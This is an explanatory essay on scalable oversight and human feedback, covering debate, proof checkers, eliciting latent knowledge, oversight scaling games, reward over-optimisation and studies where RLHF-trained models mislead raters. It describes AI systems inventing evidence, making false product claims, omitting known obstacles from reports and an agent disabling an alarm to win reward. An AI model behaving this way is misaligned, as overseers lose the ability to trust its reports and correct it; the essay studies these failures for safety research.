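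However, the auditors have to be very accurate. If the AI rater is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, auditors are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 30% of items, and the auditor will be wrong in three out of four disagreements. A slow interface with good tools would be too expensive to use for every comparison, but it could be worth the money for audits. Auditors also need ways to search for suspicious cases, because random checks would probably miss rare faults. A fault that affects one item in 10,000 has only about an 8% chance of appearing among 860 randomly chosen items.

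### Whether companies would do this work anyway

Even if better human feedback is valuable, improving it may be a poor use of safety researchers' time. AI companies have a commercial reason to do this work, because they need good feedback to make products that people like. For example, OpenAI built CriticGPT, and Google DeepMind ran the fact-checking study. Safety researchers once had reason to refine basic human feedback, because it was a better training signal than fully automatic rewards and methods such as recursive reward modeling depended on it. Now that companies use human feedback routinely, further refinements by safety researchers may add little.

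Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he thought carrying out safety work within a company's competing constraints was a bigger challenge than working out what to do. He favoured practical research that companies will use. Better rating pages fit that description, but the more easily a company can see a new page's benefit, the more likely it is to build the page without outside help.

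The objection is convincing for changes that make rating faster or raise average accuracy, since companies gain directly from both. It is weaker for accuracy on the AI's own mistakes, which an average can hide, and for detecting deception. Much of the published work on those problems has come from outside the companies. The study by Xu and colleagues and the larger one by Shi and colleagues both began in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. Companies may have run similar tests privately, but other developers can't learn from unpublished results.

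## Whether a well-equipped judge can check work beyond their own ability

To pass Christiano's test of scalability, a judge has to keep up as the systems in training become far more capable. The argument that a well-equipped judge could do this has three premises:

- Checking work is easier than doing it.
- People can break a check that is too hard into several easy ones.
- Tools and AI assistants can do the breaking up, so the person only has to answer the small questions that remain.

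If all of this is true, the rater who compared two answers about painkillers could one day compare two designs for a new drug.

### Checking and doing

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation, noting that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and that people choose sensibly between phones they couldn't build. A programmer may need all day to find a bug, but can confirm it quickly once someone names the line and the input that makes it fail. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, starts from the same premise, taken from the theory of computation.

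Arithmetic shows why a judge might be able to check work beyond their own ability, and why there are limits. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. It is harder to confirm that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, because the obvious way is to try all 24 primes up to 89. Checking that something exists is easy once someone has produced it, but checking that it doesn't exist can mean looking everywhere it might be.

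Raters have to check both claims that an answer contains a mistake and claims that it contains none. A critic who says that answer A contains a dangerous mistake can point to what it says about ibuprofen, but no single passage in answer B can show that the whole answer is free of mistakes.

In one case from research mathematics, checking a proof was much easier than finding it. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best way to place points so that many pairs are exactly one unit apart. Nobody found a better arrangement for eight decades, until an OpenAI model did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians then verified the proof, shortened it and wrote a companion paper. They were experts, though, and the proof used standard tools from another branch of mathematics. The case shows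 that experts can check a proof that experts had failed to find, but it doesn't show that a rater with no training could.

Leike accepted that there are exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a scribble is yours, and encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. He also doubted that society has a good way of telling which economic policies work. Unlike a software bug, a policy can't be tested by running the same country with and without it.

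### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is an ideal tool for a judge. Lean, the most prominent one, is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before. The person running the program doesn't need to understand the proof, and the result is no less reliable when the proof is long or ingenious.

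On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and the company had a Lean version the next day. The dates come from *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), an account of the announcement by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 1991 conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only for very short times. OpenAI published both versions of the proof.

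Another result in the same announcement shows how much work the tool saves. OpenAI's model had written a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The announcement mentioned expert reviewers for this proof, but not Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI has kept the proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Before releasing it, they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

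A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "beyond any number, there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2". This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so it means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would accept Euclid's proof without warning that the statement isn't the twin prime conjecture.

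Reading a statement is much less work than reading 1,147 pages, but it takes similar knowledge. A formal version of the local smoothing conjecture depends on definitions most people don't know, and a judge who doesn't know them can't tell whether a definition is wrong. So the checker helps mathematicians judge work far beyond what they could check alone, but it helps everyone else less.

### The proof and the explanation

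Lean also checks only the Lean code, not the readable proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a version of GPT-6 Astra a short argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model found the right factors and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the original argument.

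The team found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. Another bound differs in both its form and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that it needs the same scrutiny as any other paper. OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs.

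They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve. Because this result is about all possible texts, it doesn't prevent a careful mathematician from checking one translation.

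Training a model with a reward for code that Lean accepts encourages true theorems and working formal proofs, but it does nothing to make the accompanying explanation accurate or clear. Yuen complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one AI-written paper spent pages on routine set-up and then introduced its most important idea without comment. There was also a Lean proof, but it gave him no understanding.

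Most tasks have no statement that a checker could use. To prove that answer B is better for the patient with the sore knee, someone would have to define "better" and write down her medical history and the relevant facts about the human body. A person would then have to check each of these by eye, which is most of the original job. Even in mathematics, the checker helps only when someone has translated the work into a form it can read. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which covers ten research-level problems, notes that without expert review it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct.

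### Work that may not split

If no checker exists, the judge has to break the work into parts. Christiano proposed an especially hard test of this, in which a very large group of people who have never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for one day.

There may be no way to teach general relativity in a day to someone who starts without calculus, so the natural plan of having at least one person learn the subject may fail. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, without any one of them understanding the theory. They would still have to produce individual sentences that explain it correctly.

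Some of the work can be split into steps that people can check without knowing the subject. People who don't know calculus could check that each line of a derivation follows from the last according to written rules, though the proof assistant Lean would do it better. It is much harder to see how they would judge a sentence such as "gravity is the curvature of spacetime", or decide whether a chapter prepares its readers for the next one. A better interface might teach people faster, but if a subject takes 200 days to learn, doubling the speed would still leave 100 days of study.

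Christiano suspected that checking a finished textbook is only superficially easier than writing it. If a group could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, its members could propose steps, keep the good ones and gradually build an argument of their own. A group that can't write the book therefore probably can't check it either. This only partly conflicts with Leike's principle, because guessing and checking works only when a good next step is among the few that people would think to try. Finding the factors of an enormous number, for example, is still hard even though each guess is easy to check, because there are far too many guesses.

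### Seeing everything the agent sees

Christiano calls another difficulty informed oversight. Suppose an AI agent defends a company's computers, and a judge rewards it whenever no attack seems to have succeeded. The judge can see every bit that crosses the network, exactly as the agent receives it. But a judge who can't interpret the bits can't distinguish an attack from ordinary traffic, so the full record is almost useless. Training then favours whatever leads the judge to conclude that there was no attack, which includes disabling the alarm as well as stopping the attackers.

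A reader asked Christiano why the judge couldn't give a low score to any action whose purpose is unclear. Christiano objected that an agent restricted in this way would lose out to its rivals, an objection that also applies to Cotra's obscure financial contracts. The judge can't sort actions into safe and unclear ones anyway, since every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

The reader also suggested making the agent explain itself. That may help, but sometimes the judge needs a reason to reject an action, and the agent that proposed the action has little incentive to give one. The agent may also base its choice on complicated patterns learned from its training data, which no short explanation would convey to a person.

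A judge who is more capable than the agent may still fail to evaluate its work correctly. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that paints pictures for a judge who wants original work. Even a judge with excellent taste might reward a copy of an obscure painting that was in the agent's training data. According to Arbital, rewards work as intended if the judge's score is an "efficient" estimate of real quality relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict where the score will be wrong. The agent then can't do better than to aim for real quality.

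A tool can help with the painting problem if the agent looks up other pictures while it works, because the page can list them for the judge. If the agent instead learned a painting's style during training, there is no list to show, and the judge would need some way to examine the model itself.

### When the screen looks right and the world is wrong

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controls its many locks and machines. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the security camera will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still look good, so people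 would approve the plan.

An interface designer would first add more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but insufficient. This approach may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and they consider it dangerous to rely on it to protect a diamond from its own security system.

Developers would prefer to ask the model. A model that predicts footage from a camera that someone has tampered with must somehow represent the tampering in its internal calculations. So developers could train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

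Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the model has inferred about the room and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever the person is right. When the footage shows a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. If the people who labelled the data made mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because that model reproduces their mistakes.

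Better interfaces can remove errors from the labels, which takes away one advantage of the human simulator. But the two reporters would still score the same if the labels on simple cases were perfectly accurate, and a better interface can't supply labels for cases that nobody can judge.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked. The approach tries to tell whether the model predicts normal footage for the usual reason, that the diamond is there, or for some other reason. This requires studying the model's internal workings, and no display of its outputs can replace that study.

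### Setting two models against each other

If the judge needs to hear what is wrong with an answer, a second model could be given an incentive to point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to debate a question in a zero-sum game. The models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. At Leike's talk, an audience member said he had done something similar with physicists. He couldn't follow what they said about quantum gravity, but he learned a lot by getting two of them to argue.

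*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large software change. One model, the coder, writes the code, and another, the critic, looks for mistakes. The critic claims that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input, and the coder defends the function step by step. The critic then disputes the step that calls a library, a collection of ready-made code, saying that the library doesn't work as the coder claims. The coder cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company uses.

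When debate works, it can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is wrong. If the critic can always say which half contains the mistake, 20 rounds of halving leave the judge a single step to check. In theory, a judge with modest resources could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long for anyone to read. But the original mathematical result assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so that the honest one could always find the mistake.

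### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people took the parts of both the judge and the debaters. They began with several problems that changes in the rules could fix. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the team introduced a structured format with explicit claims and objections. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose the meaning that suited them. The remedy for this was to save a copy of the debater at the time of each statement, which the opponent could question later. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. (This is possible with an AI model, though not with a person.)

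These are effectively interface changes, and the team thought the changes dealt with the problems. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

An extreme example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater trying to show that it is prime picks a number X and claims that it has no prime factors below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the judge asks about one claim, the dishonest debater splits its range into two smaller ones, and the honest debater is no better off.

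Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could see that the honest argument is much simpler. They worried more about debates on physics problems, about things like an iceberg and a ball on a string. The dishonest debaters repeatedly chose supporting claims that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. The debaters themselves didn't know which claims were false. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many claims, so the judge couldn't reject an argument just for being complicated.

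Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much when a single error can invalidate a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. If the argument is robust enough that its conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 20 checks have about an 88% chance of finding one of them. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that judges can trust only arguments short enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They thought many important decisions can't be justified this way, and that the problem could limit amplification as well as debate.

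Judges also have to answer the small questions very reliably. In some honest arguments, the judge needed to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim to favour the right side. The unaided raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues were far less accurate than that, even on single sentences. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that breaking a question into smaller ones won't be enough if the judges have poor tools.

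Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something because they have seen many similar cases, even though they couldn't write out an argument that a beginner could check step by step. A capable model's best judgments may be hard to check for the same reason.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

In their doubly-efficient version of debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided hidden flaws by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. In the software example, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The newer prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the speed that comes from focusing on one point.

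One model, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. If the label is right, the prover gets a reward, which is larger the further the estimate is from the truth. The two models then repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgment replaces the estimator's.

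Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. In an ordinary debate, the honest side has to guess where the flaw is. Here the estimator can report that exactly one subclaim is false, with a 10% chance for each, so the overall claim fails. To recover its losses, the prover has to find a probability that is badly wrong. It will probably choose a true subclaim, on which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about one point.

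The estimator can do its job without knowing the truth, as long as the prover can't exploit the errors in its probabilities. This closely resembles the condition Arbital set for informed oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can find such probabilities with computing power comparable to the prover's, so a dishonest prover can't win on average by hiding a flaw.

The drawback is that some correct arguments lose as well. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the claim is that most do, ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, so a 1% doubt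 about each could mean a 10% doubt about the conclusion. When no stable argument is available, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the method less useful for the delicate reasoning that people most need help to check.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The guaranteed average reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d sets the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, a very weak signal for training. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover has to split questions into very few parts at a time.

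The guarantee is mathematical, and it assumes that an honest prover can answer every subquestion and that the person's final judgments are correct. The mathematics was itself hard to check, and an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

### How the odds change with the capability gap

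Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseer falls behind. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". Each model received an Elo rating in both roles. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini in the game wins about 9% of the time. The team compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The table shows the estimated success rate of oversight when Houdini's general ability is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

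| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the main set of debate questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the Guards, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

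The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, that general ability helps both equally, and that the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. The team's formula gives these chances that every stage succeeds:

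| Number of stages | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |

Adding a stage makes each gap smaller but creates another chance to fail. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single stage is best.

A better interface might act like a fixed bonus for the Guard. If it added 100 points at every stage, the chance of success over four stages would rise from 33% to 52%, while the chance over a single stage would rise from 9% to only 15%. So the same interface could help much more in a process that keeps each gap small than when someone faces a far more capable system directly.

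Engels and colleagues used only language models as Guards, so their results don't show how many points a page or tool is worth to a person. They also instructed the Houdinis to play their parts, and they assumed that success at one stage doesn't depend on what happened at another. A mistake that passes from one overseer to the next would break that assumption. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to real training, but the need for an advantage at equal ability probably carries over. A person's ability doesn't rise with each new model, so that advantage would have to come increasingly from tools and assistants.

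## Whether the help survives a system trained to satisfy the judge

Engels and colleagues told their Houdinis to beat the Guard. A model in ordinary training gets no such instruction, but training can have much the same effect because it makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether or not the scores are accurate. The training process can therefore be the adversary when Christiano's test of security is applied to a rating page.

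Training can produce answers that mislead raters even if the model doesn't plan to fool anyone. Suppose raters tend to overlook a drug's risks when an answer describes the dose in great detail. Answers with detailed doses then score well even when the drug is dangerous, and training produces more of them.

### What training does with the remaining errors

Suppose a developer tests two rating pages on ordinary outputs from a model. Raters give undeserved high scores to 10% of the outputs with the old page and 2% with the new one, so the new page looks much better.

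The developer then trains the model on scores from the new page. Suppose each misjudged output scores one point higher than all the others, perhaps because it promises more than an honest answer can. The usual training objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

As before, r is the score, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. One extra point multiplies the odds of a misjudged output by e^(1/β), which is about 55 when β is 0.25. The table shows the share of the model's outputs that raters would misjudge.

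| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% |
| After training, β = 1 | 23% | 5% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 45% | 13% |
| After training, β = 0.25 | 86% | 53% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The new page helps at every setting, but stronger optimisation can cancel the benefit. Lowering β to about 0.18 makes the new page no better than the old page was at 0.25. Real training only approximates this solution and can't reinforce an error that never appears among the model's outputs, but an error in 2% of outputs will appear many times.

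The size of the undeserved bonus matters as well as the number of errors. If misjudged outputs scored no higher than good ones, training would not favour them, and their share would stay at 2%. With a bonus of half a point and β at 0.25, their share would rise to 13% instead of 53%. A page can therefore make training safer by leading raters to give lower scores to claims they can't verify, even if they don't find the flaw. Developers also need to test a page on outputs from a model trained against it, since accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't show how a model will learn to exploit the remaining errors.

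### Over-optimisation of the reward model

In the example, the reward model copied the raters perfectly. Real reward models add errors, and optimising too hard against such a flawed model is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model, then fell beyond a certain distance.

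This distance, K, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio in the training penalty. How far a developer can safely go depends on how many comparisons the proxy has learned from, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

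√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer is leaving possible improvements unused. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. Adding comparisons brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new question. The best gold score each proxy achieved closely followed the predicted curve, although in some settings a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

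Both studies treat the gold model's verdict as the truth, so their results show how a reward model can depart from its judge, but not what happens when the judge is wrong. More comparisons can make a reward model copy the raters more closely, including their errors on the 2% of outputs that they all misjudge.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

People would soon notice if over-optimisation produced only gibberish. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training could also make mistakes harder for people to spot. Their models are very weak by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

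People approved of the system's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after it was trained, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The next table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers: reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
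| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether their outputs were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This supports improving the reward signal, since the same kind of training did much less harm when the rewards were accurate.

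The main result is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage, and in 86 to 88% of cases the opening didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

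When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in normal training.

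The rerun is encouraging for interface design. Once the reward model had the passage and could reward more than persuasive arguments, the same training made correct answers more common, even though the reward still came from general preferences rather than an answer key.

When the people giving feedback can't see the evidence, training an assistant to satisfy them can lead it to make more false or unsupported claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model in a simulated shop before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction. Customers could see only the prices, while the assistant had some or all of the product details. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information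 about the feature, that rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

The model's internal probabilities suggested that it could still tell which products had the feature almost as well as before, but its claims had become less dependent on that information. Chandna and colleagues stress, though, that training on users' reactions differs from training on paid annotators' judgments. A rating page that listed the product's features would have exposed many of the false claims immediately.

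### Arguments that persuade

Better tools leave three weak points that training can exploit. An unsound argument can persuade the supervisor, the display can omit something important, and the AI assistant can have the same faults as the model it helps to check.

In the study by Wen and colleagues, the feedback-trained model supported wrong answers with invented evidence, consistent arguments and subtle errors about cause and effect. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Untrained models invented evidence too, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, so people found it less convincing.

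A program can catch invented quotations by searching for them in the source. The search takes a fraction of a second, and no argument can change the result. If a quotation is missing, the page can mark it in red or the training system can lower the score automatically, and either response makes inventing quotations a poor way to earn reward.

The program can't detect when a genuine quotation is misleading. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, and these caused trouble even for evaluators who tried to check them. On the warfarin question, answer A might accurately quote a leaflet's advice to take ibuprofen with food but leave out the next line, which warns people on blood thinners to avoid the drug. A green tick beside the quotation could make the rater more confident in a dangerous answer.

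Once invented quotations stop earning high scores, training may favour selective ones instead. The page could show the text around each quotation, or search the leaflet for every medicine the patient takes. The rater would then see the warning whether or not the answer mentioned it. Neither feature would expose a subtle error about cause and effect, which the rater would still have to find by following the argument.

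### Reports that leave out problems

When an AI agent works for hours, a rater often reads only its final report. The report might describe a completed analysis without mentioning that a data file was missing. Every sentence could be true, and a program that checked the quotations would find nothing wrong. If raters prefer reports of smooth progress, honest reports of problems score worse.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported omissions of this kind. The two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in the coding agent Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses the phrase "known obstacles", so the models had apparently encountered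 the problems and not mentioned them.

This was not the first such problem. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that one reason was the model's occasional failure to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. Both cases show why a rating page for agents needs more than the agent's own account, though neither shows that raters' preferences caused the omissions.

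A judge with more information can catch mistakes that a check of the final answer misses. In one pass through the training data, *ContextRL* (2026) generated about 230,000 responses and gave the reward model extra context for judging them. About 20,600 of them, or 8.9%, had the right final answer but mistakes in the reasoning. A system that checked only final answers would have rewarded them all. The judge was a model, but a human rater who sees only the result would also miss these mistakes.

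A page that shows today's omissions may not show the new ones that further training produces. The usual remedy is to collect judgments of the model's latest outputs throughout training. Kompatscher and colleagues' robot interface did this by having viewers compare the robot's recent behaviour. For an agent, the page could set the final report beside a list of every file the agent failed to open and every command that returned an error. A simple program could compile that list from the agent's logs, without relying on the agent's description of its work.

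Training can make raters' errors easier to find because it can make them more common. In the earlier example, raters would misjudge about two of 100 outputs from the starting model, and about 53 of 100 after training with β at 0.25. Someone who checked those 53 slowly, with the full record, would soon see a pattern. But if the raters used the same page again, they would misjudge the new outputs too, and their labels would reinforce the mistake. Some of the new judgments therefore have to come from a more thorough process than the one that supplies most of the reward.

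Developers also need to act on what these checks find. One suggestion is to save copies of the model throughout training and, after discovering a fault, return to the last copy without it and change the training from there. If the fault persists once it has appeared, a developer can find that copy by repeatedly halving the range of copies to search, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 copies. Each check has to be good enough to recognise the fault.

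There is little direct evidence on how much fresh judgments help. Aouad and colleagues fixed their set of comparisons in advance and left collecting new ones during training to future work.

### Assistants with the same faults

When the assistant is also the model being trained, it may repeat its own mistake about ibuprofen instead of catching it. Training makes this worse because a false claim can usually earn a high score only if the assistant doesn't challenge it. The model's remaining errors are therefore increasingly ones that the assistant misses.

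A second assistant, trained independently, can help. Suppose each assistant misses the flaws in 2% of ordinary outputs, and the rater heeds a warning from either. If their misses are independent, both miss the flaws in only 0.04% of those outputs. In the earlier example with β at 0.25, the share of misjudged outputs after training would then be about 2% instead of 53%. With β at 0.1, however, it would still be about 90%. If both assistants miss the same flaws, the second brings no benefit.

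Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini overlapped considerably, even though different companies trained them. Using another company's model therefore does not ensure independence. Developers would have to measure how often the assistants miss the same flaws, preferably on outputs from a model that was trained against one of them.

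Planted errors may not be a reliable substitute for real ones in such tests. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method, based on a model's internal activity, that had identified planted faults almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on mistakes from their own feedback-trained models. An assistant that catches planted bugs may likewise miss the mistakes that training produces.

Steinhardt's specialised assistants could be more independent in one respect, because he expects them to be much smaller than the models they study and therefore less likely to develop unexpected behaviour of their own. But a more capable model could still learn to exploit an assistant's weaknesses, even if the assistant grades outputs better than any person. If developers use the assistant only for audits, the model has less opportunity to learn those weaknesses, but the assistant contributes nothing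 to the reward signal. Developers could compromise by using one assistant during training and keeping another for audits.

### A supervisor that learns alongside the planner

An independent assistant may avoid the model's faults but lack its knowledge. In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano argued for an arrangement that addresses this lack of knowledge, in which a planning model proposes actions and a supervising model helps people evaluate them. The two models share most of one neural network and learn from the same data. If the planner uses a calculator or runs an experiment, the supervisor also receives the result.

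People score the planner's proposals with the supervisor's help. They also score the supervisor's answers to questions such as how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature. They can ask the supervisor follow-up questions and compare its answers with alternatives. The supervisor can get some predictions wrong, as long as its answers are at least as accurate as the information that the planner's calculations reflect.

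Christiano expects this because the information is already in the shared network. Training could always produce a supervisor that reports it, and would produce a different one only if it scored even better. If the planner becomes better at predicting the effects of its actions, the supervisor can use the same improvement to explain them.

A critic in the discussion offered a counterexample. Suppose people and the supervisor can reliably judge a plan's effects over one day, and the planner learns to avoid plans that look bad over that period. Once the planner can plan years ahead, it proposes something whose harm appears only after several years, and the people and the supervisor approve it.

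Christiano replied that the story skips the most important step, how the planner learned to look years ahead. It can't have learned by carrying out thousands of plans that each took years. It might have learned general methods of prediction from shorter tasks, or become better at reasoning from what it already knew. The supervisor could also use either improvement. The critic suggested that the planner might learn by trying things out in the world, but in Christiano's arrangement the supervisor learns from those trials too.

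The critic then argued that the planner could become part of a larger system of tools, stored notes and other AI models, so that less and less of the important work would happen inside the shared network. Christiano thought this mostly postponed the question, because people and the supervisor would also evaluate the planner's decisions to build or join such a system. If that evaluation failed, he wanted to know why it failed at that step.

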